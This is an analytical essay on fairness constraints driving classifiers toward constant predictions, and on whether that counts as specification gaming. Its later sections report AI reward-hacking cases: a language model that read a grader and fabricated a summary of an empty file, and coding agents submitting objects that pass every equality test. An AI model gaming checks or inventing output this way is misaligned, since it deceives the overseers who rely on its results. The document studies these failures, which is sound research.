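Adel and colleagues add a layer near the top of an ordinary neural network. The layer turns the facts about a defendant into a set of numbers, called a representation, which feeds two classifiers. One predicts reoffending, and the other, called the adversary, is trained to predict race.

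During training, the adversary learns to predict race. The gradient of its loss changes sign before it reaches the added layer, so the layer learns to make race harder to predict. The gradient from the classifier that predicts reoffending keeps its sign, which pushes the layer to keep information about the outcome. A weight, $\beta$, sets the balance between the two gradients.

This version is designed for demographic parity. To equalise error rates instead, Adel and colleagues multiply each person's part of the adversary's loss by the error in that person's predicted outcome. People whose outcomes the network predicts correctly then add little to the loss, so the layer is trained to hide race mainly among those whose outcomes it predicts incorrectly.

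The design could produce a constant classifier. If the added layer mapped every defendant to zero, the adversary would get no information about race, but the outcome classifier would also receive the same input for everyone and so give everyone the same label. Adel and colleagues point out this trivial solution and rely on the outcome classifier's loss to prevent it. That loss rises when the representation carries no information, but as with any penalty, the protection depends on the weight.

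They use "mode collapse" to mean a separate problem, which they illustrate with images of handwritten digits. Suppose training compares only two or three of the ten digits, and the network learns to represent those in much the same way for both groups. The adversary can no longer tell the groups apart, so training settles. The representation then covers only a small part of the data, though the predicted labels may still vary.

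Adel and colleagues try to prevent mode collapse by making each training batch more varied. They start with a few random people and repeatedly add the person least like those already in the batch. On COMPAS, this raised accuracy from 88.4% to 88.7%. They present mode collapse as a general risk of adversarial training and don't report that it occurred on COMPAS.

Adel and colleagues' network did not make constant predictions on COMPAS either. Always predicting the more common class would be correct for 53% of their 5,278 defendants, far below the 88% accuracy. Without the adversary, their network was 89.3% accurate, with gaps between groups of 21 points in the false positive rate and 29 in the false negative rate. The adversary reduced both gaps to about one point. They also increased $\beta$ to 3, ten times the value they selected for COMPAS, and accuracy levelled off above 80%.

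These accuracies are suspiciously high, though. Other researchers get between 66% and 69% from unconstrained classifiers on COMPAS, and Zhong and Tandon estimated a ceiling of 69.5% for any classifier that satisfies equalized odds on their version of the data. One possible explanation is that the 12 features included information recorded after the prediction date. ProPublica's file has such columns, including one that marks whether the person reoffended at any time.

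The figures for the unconstrained network are also barely consistent with each other. If the gaps had their usual directions, the network would have made at least 318 false positives among Black defendants and 238 false negatives among white defendants, or 556 mistakes. Its accuracy of 89.3% corresponds to about 565 mistakes in total, so it would have made almost no others, which is possible but unlikely.

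If the features did reveal the outcome, we learn little from the experiment about how much equalizing error rates reduces accuracy, because a nearly perfect classifier already has nearly equal error rates. The comparison with other methods is more informative. Adel and colleagues list ten earlier fairness methods on COMPAS, and the least accurate, Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, still scored 64.4%. But they report the smallest gap that each of these methods achieved in any of its settings, so a method's accuracy and its gaps may come from different classifiers.

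### Training that oscillates

Constrained training on COMPAS can also fail to converge. Jiang and Nachum note that earlier work by Cotter and colleagues showed a multiplier method may have no solution to converge to. With a neural network, a small change in the multiplier can switch training to a very different classifier, and the next change can switch it back.

Even a small network with a single hidden layer of 10 units can oscillate on ProPublica's data. When one was trained to give Black, white, male and female defendants the same true positive rate, its error rate and parity violation were still rising and falling from one pass to the next after 500 passes through the training data.

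Oscillation is a pattern across the classifiers that training produces, so it can occur without any one of them collapsing. Training can swing between two useful classifiers that favour different groups, or between a useful classifier and a constant one, as in the earlier example where training could reach only two classifiers. A graph of fluctuating error rates doesn't distinguish these cases unless it also shows the trivial error.

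The average error shows that this network rarely, if ever, predicted one class for everyone. Its training error was 29.4% without constraints. With them, the error averaged 30.1% over all 500 passes. A constant classifier would have been wrong for about 45% of these defendants. If the network had been constant in even a tenth of the passes, and otherwise as accurate as the unconstrained one, the average would have been about 31%.

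The classifiers' violations largely cancelled across passes, so the average violation was only 0.2 points, compared with 9.7 for the unconstrained network. Choosing at random among a few of the classifiers for each prediction removed the violation at an error rate of 29.4%, the same as without constraints. All these results are from the training data, and results on new defendants could be less fair. They still show that training can fail to converge even when it could produce good, fair classifiers.

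### COMPAS results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not produced a clear collapse on COMPAS either. Barthakur and Chamon's exact demographic parity constraint barely changed the share of defendants the model labelled positive. That share is more direct evidence than accuracy, because a collapse would have moved it towards 0% or 100%.

Their result concerns demographic parity, which is often the harsher rule when base rates differ. It doesn't prove that equalized odds would be as harmless for the same model, because the two rules constrain different rates.

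A constant classifier can also win at a later stage, when somebody chooses among finished models. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) study an organisation that has several classifiers and must find the best one while using them on real cases. A hospital might send each patient's record to one of three models that predict readmission, for example, and learn a month later whether the prediction was right. The method gives each classifier the score

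$$U = \text{accuracy} - \lambda\cdot\text{gap} - \text{cost}$$

where the gap is usually the one for demographic parity, and the cost is that of asking the classifier for a prediction. The method keeps a range of plausible values for each classifier's accuracy and gap, and narrows it as outcomes arrive.

This score has the same form as a fixed fairness penalty, so it has a break-even weight too. Kher and colleagues also test the extreme case in which accuracy has zero weight. If one of the candidates had predicted one class for everyone, it would have had no fairness gap, and no other candidate could have scored better.

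The experiments used 18 classifiers trained on each tabular data set, including some with a fairness penalty and some deliberately biased. COMPAS was among the additional experiments. Because the classifiers were already trained, the experiments test how well the method picks among them and offer no evidence about how often training produces a constant classifier.

### Nearly constant classifiers on other data

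The clearest published example of collapse is on the Adult data set. Lohaus and colleagues compared several methods with a constant classifier, which predicts one class for everyone, on six data sets and repeated each experiment ten times. On Adult, every method that achieved demographic parity ended up close to the constant classifier.

The paper's own method, SearchFair, adds a signed penalty, so that a low weight favours one group and a high weight favours the other. The true gap between the groups changes smoothly as the weight increases, so it must be zero at some weight. SearchFair finds that weight by testing the midpoint of the range, keeping the half in which the gap changes sign, and repeating this ten times.

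Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge that the argument guarantees parity but not accuracy. The gap may cross zero at a useful classifier or at one that gives everyone the same label. On Dutch census records and celebrity photographs, SearchFair reached parity with only a slight loss of accuracy, unlike on Adult.

This result is weak evidence about equal error rates because the rule was demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier would violate on Adult. Lohaus and colleagues also tested equal opportunity, but they report the collapse only for demographic parity.

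Adult also makes a constant classifier much cheaper than COMPAS does, because about 76% of the people in it have low incomes.

Demographic parity doesn't always force a collapse on Adult either. Under the same rule, Jiang and Nachum's reweighting method had an error rate of 16.5%, more than 7 points below the constant classifier's, and a violation of only 0.4 points. Their classifier's inputs included each person's sex and race, whereas Lohaus and colleagues removed the protected characteristic. When Jiang and Nachum removed sex and race too, the error rate rose only to 17.4%, but the violation grew to 3.3 points.

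A useful classifier with near-parity therefore exists on Adult, at least for a model that is given each person's group. Lohaus and colleagues required exact parity from models that weren't given this information, and a nearly constant classifier may have been the best such models could achieve.

The result closest to a collapse under equalized odds comes from data on crime in 1,994 American communities. The task is to predict whether a community's crime rate is above the 70th percentile, so 30% of communities are positive, and the best constant prediction, negative for every community, is wrong about 30% of the time. Jiang and Nachum split the communities at the median share of white residents, and did the same for Black, Asian and Hispanic residents, which gave eight overlapping groups.

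An unconstrained classifier was wrong for 11.6% of communities, but the true positive rate of at least one group differed from the overall rate by 55 points. Under equalized odds, the error rate rose to 28.5% with the multiplier method and 26.7% with reweighting, which erased most of the classifier's advantage over predicting one class for every community. Neither method produced a constant classifier, which would have had no violation, because violations of 10 and 8 points remained.

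Under demographic parity, reweighting had an error rate of 30.1% and a violation of about one point, almost exactly the figures for a constant classifier. This does not prove that the classifier was constant, because one whose positive predictions were right half the time would have the same error rate and could also have a small violation.

The results for equal opportunity on the same data suggest that much of the loss was avoidable. Separate cutoffs gave an error rate of 17.6% and a violation of 6 points, while the two training methods gave error rates of about 27% and 28% and violations of 8 and 9 points. The constraint allowed a much better classifier than either training method produced, although separate cutoffs have the advantage of treating each combination of groups differently.

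### How well the evidence documents collapse

To put the equalized odds results on a common scale, the table shows what percentage of its accuracy lead over a constant each classifier keeps. A classifier at 0% is no more accurate than a constant. The trivial accuracy in the two COMPAS rows for Jiang and Nachum is an assumption taken from other versions of the data.

| Data and study | Method | Unconstrained accuracy | Accuracy under equalized odds | Trivial accuracy | Share of lead kept |
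|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Adel and colleagues | Adversarial network | 89.3% | 88.4% | 53% | 98% |
| COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues | Covariance constraint | 66.8% | 66.1% | 53% | 95% |
| COMPAS, Zafar and colleagues | Adjustment after training | 66.8% | 64.5% | 53% | 83% |
| COMPAS, Jiang and Nachum | Reweighting | 68.5% | 64.9% | 53–56% | 72–77% |
| COMPAS, Jiang and Nachum | Multiplier method | 68.5% | 57.3% | 53–56% | 12–28% |
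| Adult, Jiang and Nachum | Reweighting | 85.9% | 85.4% | 76% | 96% |
| Adult, Jiang and Nachum | Multiplier method | 85.9% | 81.0% | 76% | 51% |
| Communities, Jiang and Nachum | Reweighting | 88.4% | 73.4% | 70% | 18% |
| Communities, Jiang and Nachum | Multiplier method | 88.4% | 71.5% | 70% | 8% |

Equal-error-rate constraints did not generally drive classifiers on COMPAS to predict one class for everyone. Four of the five methods kept more than two-thirds of their lead, and the fifth still predicted both classes. The results better support the narrower claim that some training methods lose most of a classifier's accuracy on COMPAS when others don't. On all three data sets in the table, the multiplier method kept less of the lead than reweighting did, which suggests that the choice of method matters as well as the constraint.

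The evidence that classifiers actually collapse is stronger for demographic parity than for equalized odds, because Lohaus and colleagues compared their Adult classifiers directly with a constant one. For equalized odds, the evidence is mainly the low accuracy on the communities data and the remark about degenerate solutions. This makes collapse a credible risk, but the evidence doesn't include a clearly identified constant classifier on real data.

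Published tables may make collapse look rarer than it is. Jiang and Nachum relaxed their constraints until the degenerate solutions disappeared, which is a sensible way to get a usable classifier but leaves the failures out of the published results. Other researchers may do the same without mentioning it. Most of these studies report accuracy and parity gaps but not the share of people the classifier labels positive, which would show whether its predictions were nearly constant.

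## Whether the collapse is specification gaming

There is no clearly identified constant classifier to judge. Whether a collapse would count as specification gaming depends largely on why training produced a constant classifier, and especially on whether a better optimiser would have avoided it.

### What counts as gaming

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind define specification gaming as meeting the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They write that leaving out a requirement can make a specification "easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution". That description fits a parity rule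 with no accuracy requirement fairly well.

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the specification is a score that the system is trained to raise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, describes it as improving a measured objective "by exploiting omissions or artifacts" instead of improving the intended outcome. Fairness formulas have both, since a parity gap omits accuracy and a surrogate constraint has artifacts such as sensitivity to a few extreme scores.

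Neither definition requires the system to want anything. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. A logistic regression can meet both conditions.

Some of the standard examples of specification gaming are just as mindless. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm that had to repair a faulty sorting program. The program it produced always returned an empty list, and passed because the tests checked only that the elements were in order. This is very close to a constant classifier, which also gives the same output for every input and passes its test trivially. A public list of gaming examples includes classifiers too. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post about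 that list, mentions neural networks that had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The two kinds came in alternating order, so the networks learned the order and nothing about mushrooms.

### Scoring the constant under a formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace "intended outcome" with a second score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the classifier. Let $J_1$ be the score that a policy gets from the proxy objective and $J_2$ its score on the true one. The two objectives are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

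$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If only the attic earns a reward, cleaning it scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the attic and the bedroom both earn a reward, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen.

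Applying this to COMPAS requires specifying the court's true objective. Suppose the court would give up one percentage point of accuracy to reduce the total parity gap by ten percentage points. Its true objective is then to minimise the error plus 0.1 times the gap. The table scores four classifiers on that objective and on three proxies, using the error rates and gaps from Zafar and colleagues. Lower scores are better.

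| Classifier | Court's true objective | Gap alone | Error + 0.5 × gap | Error + 10 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.380 | 0.48 | 0.572 | 5.132 |
| Constrained in training | 0.353 | 0.14 | 0.409 | 1.739 |
| Adjusted after training | 0.357 | 0.02 | 0.365 | 0.555 |
| Constant ("nobody reoffends") | 0.470 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.470 |

The court ranks the constant classifier last, but ranking by the error-rate gap alone puts it first, and so does giving the gap a weight of 10. Both proxies are therefore hackable, and a search that successfully optimizes either one will return the constant classifier. With the moderate weight of 0.5, the constant classifier ranks below both of the fairer classifiers.

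The moderate proxy is still hackable because it ranks the constant classifier above the unconstrained one, while the court ranks them the other way round. But the proxy scores the adjusted classifier highest, and that classifier is nearly the best by the court's standard, so a hackable proxy can still lead to a good result. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict definition of hackability because they make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes, and a search that stops early could end at either member of a wrongly ranked pair.

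The requirement is strict when a developer can mix classifiers at random. Among random mixtures of these four, every penalty weight other than the court's own 0.1 ranks some pair in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards in general. If all randomised policies are available, two objectives that each distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way. Their proof only works for rewards that add up action by action. A parity gap doesn't add up this way, because one more false positive can widen or narrow it depending on the group, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, though its conclusion holds here.

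Hackability alone cannot establish that a collapse is specification gaming, because nearly any penalty weight counts as hackable, including the ones that work well. Looking at what happened when a collapse occurred is more informative.

### The formula prefers the constant

At a weight of 10, the constant classifier has the lowest objective value of the four, so training that returns it has worked as specified. This is specification gaming in the ordinary sense, because the classifier meets the developer's objective but not the purpose behind it. A stronger optimiser would return the same classifier more reliably.

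One objection to calling the collapse specification gaming is that the formula already penalises it, because prediction error is one of its terms. The Lego reward, by contrast, had no term for stacking. On this view, the developer asked for a trade-off between accuracy and parity, and the collapsed classifier is such a trade-off.

But a term can be in the objective and still have too little weight. At a penalty weight of 10, closing one point of the gap counts as much as ten points of accuracy, a trade hardly any court would accept. If a court did accept it, the collapse would not be gaming, because the constant classifier would be what the court wanted. The error is in setting the weight, and it's easy to make because the weight that causes a collapse depends on the base rate, the penalty's formula and the classifiers that training can reach.

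It is harder to say whether the collapse is specification gaming when no better classifier satisfies the rule. In the 800-person example adapted from Pinzón and colleagues, labelling everyone positive was right 65% of the time, and no classifier that satisfied equal opportunity did better. There was therefore no loophole, even though the informal definition seems to fit because the predictions satisfy the rule but are useless.

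The formal definition handles this better because applying it requires knowing how strictly the developer wants the constraint enforced. If equal opportunity is non-negotiable, the developer's true objective also ranks the constant classifier first, so there is no reversal, and the developer learns from the collapse that the request was impossible. If the developer would in fact accept the unconstrained classifier, which had 68.75% accuracy and a 64-point gap in true positive rates, then the constraint overstated what the developer wanted, and the collapse results from that misstatement.

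My reading of the word "gaming" would exclude the first of these, but the DeepMind wording doesn't clearly do so.

### Training misses a better classifier

Suppose instead that the weight is 0.5 and training returns the constant classifier, which scores 0.470, when the adjusted classifier would have scored 0.365. The specified objective correctly ranked the useful fair classifier first, but training failed to minimize it.

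A collapse due to poor training isn't gaming under the DeepMind account, in which gaming results from a fault in the specification and not in the algorithm. A better optimiser should remove such a collapse, whereas Krakovna and colleagues warn that gaming can get worse as algorithms improve, because a strong optimiser may find an unintended solution that a weak one would miss.

Some of the large losses on COMPAS look like this kind of failure. For example, under equal opportunity, Jiang and Nachum's multiplier method failed to find a classifier that was both fairer and more accurate than the one it returned. They also discarded runs with tighter constraints as degenerate. If the classifiers from those runs predicted one class for everyone, failed training is the most likely explanation for them too.

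The distinction between a faulty specification and weak search is less clear than this suggests. Skalse and colleagues point out that many accepted examples of reward hacking aren't optimal under the proxy either. If training starts from the unconstrained classifier, which scores 0.572 at a weight of 0.5, and moves to the constant at 0.470, the formula has rewarded a step that made the classifier worse by the court's standard. In that case, the specification caused the step, though training went no further because the search was weak.

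*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly describes a behavior that it calls an exploration failure and also treats as reward hacking. It tested language models in small text-based worlds with an observed reward and a hidden safety objective. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, the models locked into a locally rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one. This persisted in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and neither prompts to explore nor several changes to the training fixed it.

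I would still separate the two for classifiers, because one can usually check whether the fair alternative scores better on the formula used in training. If it does, the formula does not have to be changed to rank the fair classifier higher.

Failed training isn't goal misgeneralisation either, the other well-known way for a system to go wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though the specification was correct, and a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone isn't competently pursuing any goal.

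### A surrogate hides the gap

The failure closest to reward hacking occurs without collapse, when training satisfies the surrogate constraint but leaves the true error rates unequal.

In the earlier example of two groups with 100 truly negative people each, the model satisfied the surrogate by giving three people extreme scores without changing anyone's label.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. It trained models on rewards from an AI judge with a known bias, such as scoring answers higher when they praise themselves, and also tracked a clean reward. After a certain point, the biased reward kept rising while the clean one levelled off or fell.

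Levelling off isn't quite enough for the formal definition, which needs a strict reversal, but one is easy to construct. Take the same two groups and correct ten of Group A's 60 false positives by moving their scores from 1 to $-1$:

| Change to Group A | Difference in average scores | True FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 30 points |
| Three scores lowered to $-21$ | 0 | 30 points |
| Ten false positives corrected | 0.4 | 20 points |

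The three extreme scores reduce the surrogate more than the ten corrections do, even though the ten corrections reduce the true gap more and make the classifier more accurate. Training that produces the extreme scores exploits a fault in the surrogate's formula. A constant classifier doesn't rely on that fault, because it closes both the surrogate gap and the true gap.

A constant classifier's parity score is accurate, although parity has little value by itself. A developer who defines specification gaming narrowly, as a high score on a faulty measure, should therefore worry more about surrogates than about collapse.

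### People pick the model with the smallest gap

A developer can also select a constant classifier after training. Suppose a developer trains twenty classifiers with different penalty weights, nineteen of them useful and one collapsed, and keeps the one with the smallest parity gap on test data. That will usually be the collapsed one, because its gap is exactly zero and the useful ones will nearly always show some gap, if only from sampling noise.

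The training runs here may all have worked properly, except one with an unreasonable weight that the developer included for completeness. The selection rule is the proxy, and choosing the top scorer from a list is a form of optimisation, so any specification gaming comes from the whole procedure, including the developer.

The evolved sorting program came about in much the same way. Evolutionary algorithms generate variants and keep the ones with the best scores, so a program that returns an empty list can survive without aiming at the test.

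Selection can also work against collapse. Jiang and Nachum loosened their constraints until the solutions stopped being degenerate, so their selection rule excluded degenerate solutions, which the parity constraint alone did not.

### Goodhart's law in fair learning

The selection example is a textbook case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that anyone who turns a fairness measure into a training constraint must assume the law has an exception.

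A parity gap is a good measure before anybody optimises it. If a hospital trains a classifier for accuracy alone and then finds similar error rates for men and women, the classifier probably works about equally well for both. Once the classifier is trained to reduce the gap, a small gap may instead mean that training made predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate, or made the classifier predict the same class for everyone.

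*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats Goodhart's law as a type of reward gaming in which optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. Its experiments used small simulated worlds with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

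A fairness penalty can follow the same curve. As its weight increases from zero, each of the four COMPAS classifiers in turn has the best penalized score, from the unconstrained one to the constant one. Their scores on the court's true objective, where lower is better, are 0.380, 0.353, 0.357 and 0.470. A small weight therefore improves the result, a larger one changes it little, and a very large one makes it worse than with no penalty.

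The sudden drop at the end also matches what Karwowski and colleagues saw. They represent the available policies as a solid with flat faces. The optimiser climbs in a straight line until it hits a face, then has to turn, and each turn may take it away from the true objective. In one illustration, the policy jumps to a different corner once the proxy differs enough from the true reward. This is only an analogy, because the penalised gap isn't linear like their rewards, but the constant classifiers do sit at corners of the region of error rates that each group can reach.

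Weerts and colleagues say that fairness measures simplify complicated moral ideas, so a classifier can satisfy a measure without distributing benefits and burdens fairly. A constant classifier is the most blatant example, but their criticism also applies to classifiers that have not collapsed.

### Levelling down

One can make two groups equal by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. Philosophers call the second option levelling down, and use it as an objection to caring about equality for its own sake.

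In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness methods reach parity by making every group worse off, or by lowering performance for the better-performing groups.

Weerts and colleagues trace the problem to the limits of adjustments made after training. Changing the cutoffs can't make a risk score more informative about the group for which it works badly. If the score is simply better for one group, the method of Hardt and colleagues equalises the error rates by adding random mistakes to that group's predictions. With a disease test and no limit on treatment, this doesn't help patients in the other group. Where places are limited, as with job interviews, it may help people in the other group, because each mistaken rejection opens a place that one of them could get.

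A collapse is the extreme case of this, since it discards the useful information about both groups. Based on the error rates in Zafar and colleagues, their unconstrained classifier was right for about 67% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants. Predicting that nobody reoffends is right for 48% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants. Accuracy therefore falls by 19 points for Black defendants, whose treatment started the controversy, and by 5 points for white defendants.

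The defendants themselves may not be worse off when the classifier predicts that nobody will reoffend. If the court releases everybody with a negative prediction, the Black defendants whom the unconstrained classifier wrongly flagged (35% of those who did not reoffend, or about 17% of all Black defendants) no longer risk being held for crimes they wouldn't have committed. This is levelling up from a defendant's point of view, but the harm falls on the victims of people who do reoffend, and the error rates don't include those victims as a group with a claim. Predicting that everybody will reoffend achieves the same parity, but gives all 2,795 people who didn't reoffend the high-risk label.

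So the levelling-down objection is strongest for tasks like disease detection, where predicting that nobody is sick leaves every sick patient in every group untreated. It is weaker where one of the labels benefits everyone who receives it.

Most people who ask for equal error rates presumably want better treatment for the group that is doing badly. A useless classifier doesn't provide that, so for them a collapse defeats the purpose of the constraint. A strict egalitarian could reply that unequal treatment by a court is wrong in itself, and that ending it achieves something even if nobody's prediction improves. On that view, the collapse serves the constraint's purpose, even though it makes the classifier useless.

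### A constant decision can be right

There is a more down-to-earth defence of constant classifiers, which is that treating everyone alike is sometimes the best policy. Weerts and colleagues give the standard formula for the cutoff at which to act on a calibrated risk score. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

$$t^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. With equal costs the cutoff is 50%. If wrongly detaining someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, it is 75%.

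By ProPublica's counts, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher-risk went on to reoffend. A court that had only this label, and thought a wrongful detention more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful release, should therefore release everyone. That isn't an extreme view. (The full scores from 1 to 10 single out some riskier people, so a court that used them would need a higher ratio before it released everybody.)

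If a court reaches this conclusion by weighing the consequences, its constant policy is intended and isn't specification gaming. But a parity penalty doesn't weigh those consequences, so a classifier trained with one would agree with the court only by luck. If it collapses to "nobody reoffends", that is because most people in the data didn't reoffend. With slightly different data, it would have collapsed to "everybody reoffends" and been just as fair by the same rule.

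Predicting is also different from deciding. A court that releases everyone can still use accurate predictions to decide who gets a hearing reminder or a place on a support programme, but a collapsed classifier can't help with those choices.

Under the definitions, whether a behavior is specification gaming depends on what was intended, as an experiment on coding agents illustrates. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gave language models different instructions about cheating on their tests. One version said that reward hacking was "considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case" because it would reveal weaknesses in the tests, and another said that all such hacks were undesirable. The same test-cheating code would be gaming only under the second instruction.

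### A flaw that everybody knows about

Shah and colleagues describe specification gaming as the result of a flaw that the designers did not foresee. The collapse fits this description poorly, because designers have foreseen it for years. Hardt and colleagues mentioned trivial predictors in the paper that introduced equalized odds, and Adel and colleagues warned that their own network had a trivial solution.

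*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) considers only nonconstant classifiers when looking for the best one that satisfies predictive parity. It would have had to exclude constant classifiers anyway, because one of the two predictive rates is undefined for them, so the exclusion is weaker evidence of what designers intend than it looks.

But I think knowing about a flaw in general is different from foreseeing it in a particular project. Game designers know that players exploit scoring rules, yet this knowledge didn't prevent the boat from going round in circles. A developer may have read about trivial solutions without knowing that a weight of 0.5, harmless on one data set, will cause a collapse on another where positives are rarer.

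Another objection is that a collapse is too obvious to deceive anyone. Reward hacking is usually worrying because the numbers look good, whereas a constant classifier's 53% accuracy on COMPAS looks terrible. But none of the definitions requires the failure to be hidden, and anyone who watched the boat could see that it wasn't racing.

Besides, the accuracy doesn't always look terrible. It is about 76% on the Adult data, and Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a rare cancer, for which a classifier that tells every patient they are healthy can be more than 99% accurate. It would also have perfect parity, but it would never find a case. When the classes are imbalanced, a collapse can lose little accuracy during training, which also makes it hard to detect from the accuracy afterwards.

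### A language model and an empty file

A case from the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues shows what a collapse has in common with reward hacking in current AI systems. They gave language models a set of data-entry tasks, each described in its own file. One file should have contained an article to summarise but was empty. The instructions said that a program would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right basic format.

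In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, noticed the empty file and opened the grading program. It saw that the program checked only the format and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. It could have left the answer out or reported the problem. The researchers counted a run as gaming only if the answer passed the check and didn't mention that anything was missing.

| | Constant classifier | Invented summary |
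|---|---|---|
| Who sets the proxy | The developer, through the training formula or the rule for choosing a model | The researchers, through a deliberately loose grading program |
| What the proxy leaves out | Whether the predictions are any use | Whether the summary matches a real article |
| What exploits it | The same label for everybody | A well-formatted answer with nothing behind it |
| What gives it away | A count of the positive labels | A look at the empty file |

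Both outputs have the form that the check requires but contain no information about what they are supposed to describe. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* includes an even closer parallel to the constant classifier, in which the submitted code returns an object that counts as equal to anything. The code then passes every test that compares its answer with the right one, much as a classifier that gives everyone the same label passes every comparison of error rates.

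The invented summary is harder to spot than the constant classifier. The classifier's output is a column of identical labels, while the summary looks plausible to someone who reads only the answers. They would have to compare it with the source to discover the invention, and in ordinary use that may never happen.

Claude also reached the exploit differently, by reading the grading program and acting on what it found. A logistic regression has no access to its training objective and reaches the exploit through gradient updates alone. This difference doesn't affect whether the collapse meets the definitions, but it does affect what else to expect from the system. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) found that language models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's real training environments could become badly misaligned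 in other ways. A collapsed classifier has no other behaviour that could become misaligned, so calling the collapse reward hacking is reasonable but shouldn't raise the same concern.

In four pairs of language models, the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. This was partly because some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough through the data-entry tasks to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues predicted that more optimisation would make behaviour worse when the specification is faulty. The reverse happens when a classifier collapses because its training was too weak.

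One of the study's own measures of gaming has the same weakness as a parity gap. In a customer-service task, the model is told to share a link at the end of each conversation so that the customer can rate it. The researchers measure gaming as how much more often the model withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one. This can detect selective withholding, but a model that never shared the link would score zero and pass as honest while ignoring its instructions every time.

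## Tests that reveal a collapsed classifier

An evaluator who sees only a parity gap of zero can't tell a good fair classifier from a constant one. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) relies on constant classifiers to guarantee that its fairness constraints have a solution. Other checks can distinguish a constant classifier from a good one. The simplest needs only the predicted labels, while later ones need true outcomes, predicted scores or access to the network.

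### Positive labels in each group

The evaluator can start by measuring the share of each group that the classifier labels positive. A share of 0% in every group, or 100% in every group, means the classifier is constant. A share of 2% when about half the group is truly positive suggests it is nearly constant. This check doesn't need true outcomes, so a developer can run it after every round of training, and on new cases long before their outcomes are known.

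The share of people labeled positive across the whole population can look normal even when a classifier gives everyone in each group the same label. Benger and Ligett describe a degenerate solution of this kind to a different fairness rule, sufficiency, under which people with the same predicted label must have the same chance of being positive in every group. If a classifier labels everyone positive in the group with the higher base rate and everyone negative in the other, neither label occurs in both groups, so there is nothing to compare between them. On the COMPAS counts from Zafar and colleagues, such a classifier would predict that every Black defendant reoffends and no white defendant does. It would label an unremarkable 60% of people positive, and its accuracy of 56% would beat the best constant classifier by nearly three percentage points. Computing the share for each group would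 reveal the problem, since the shares would be 100% and 0%, and so would testing for equalized odds.

Counting how many people receive each label can make a useless classifier look sound or a good one look collapsed. A classifier that labels a random 47% of COMPAS defendants positive matches the base rate, but its labels are unrelated to who reoffends. When only 1% of patients have a disease, a good classifier will label nearly everyone healthy.

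### The full confusion matrix

Once the evaluator knows the true outcomes, they can fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix for each group. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and 500 people in Group A and 400 in Group B are actually positive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 10 | 8 |
| False negatives | 490 | 392 |
| False positives | 10 | 12 |
| True negatives | 490 | 588 |

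The classifier's false positive rate is 2% and its false negative rate is 98% in both groups, so the parity gap is zero. But it labels only 2% of each group positive. Its accuracy is 54.8%, slightly below the 55% it would get by labelling everyone negative.

The two error rates also add up to 100%, so a truly negative person is as likely to get a positive label as a truly positive one. The labels therefore carry no information about outcomes within either group. Checking this sum also detects the classifier that labels a random 47% of people positive, since its FPR is 47% and its FNR is 53%.

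An undefined PPV or false omission rate is also a useful warning sign, but the rate becomes defined once an otherwise constant classifier makes a single prediction of the other class. In the example, PPV equals the base rate in each group, 50% in Group A and 40% in Group B.

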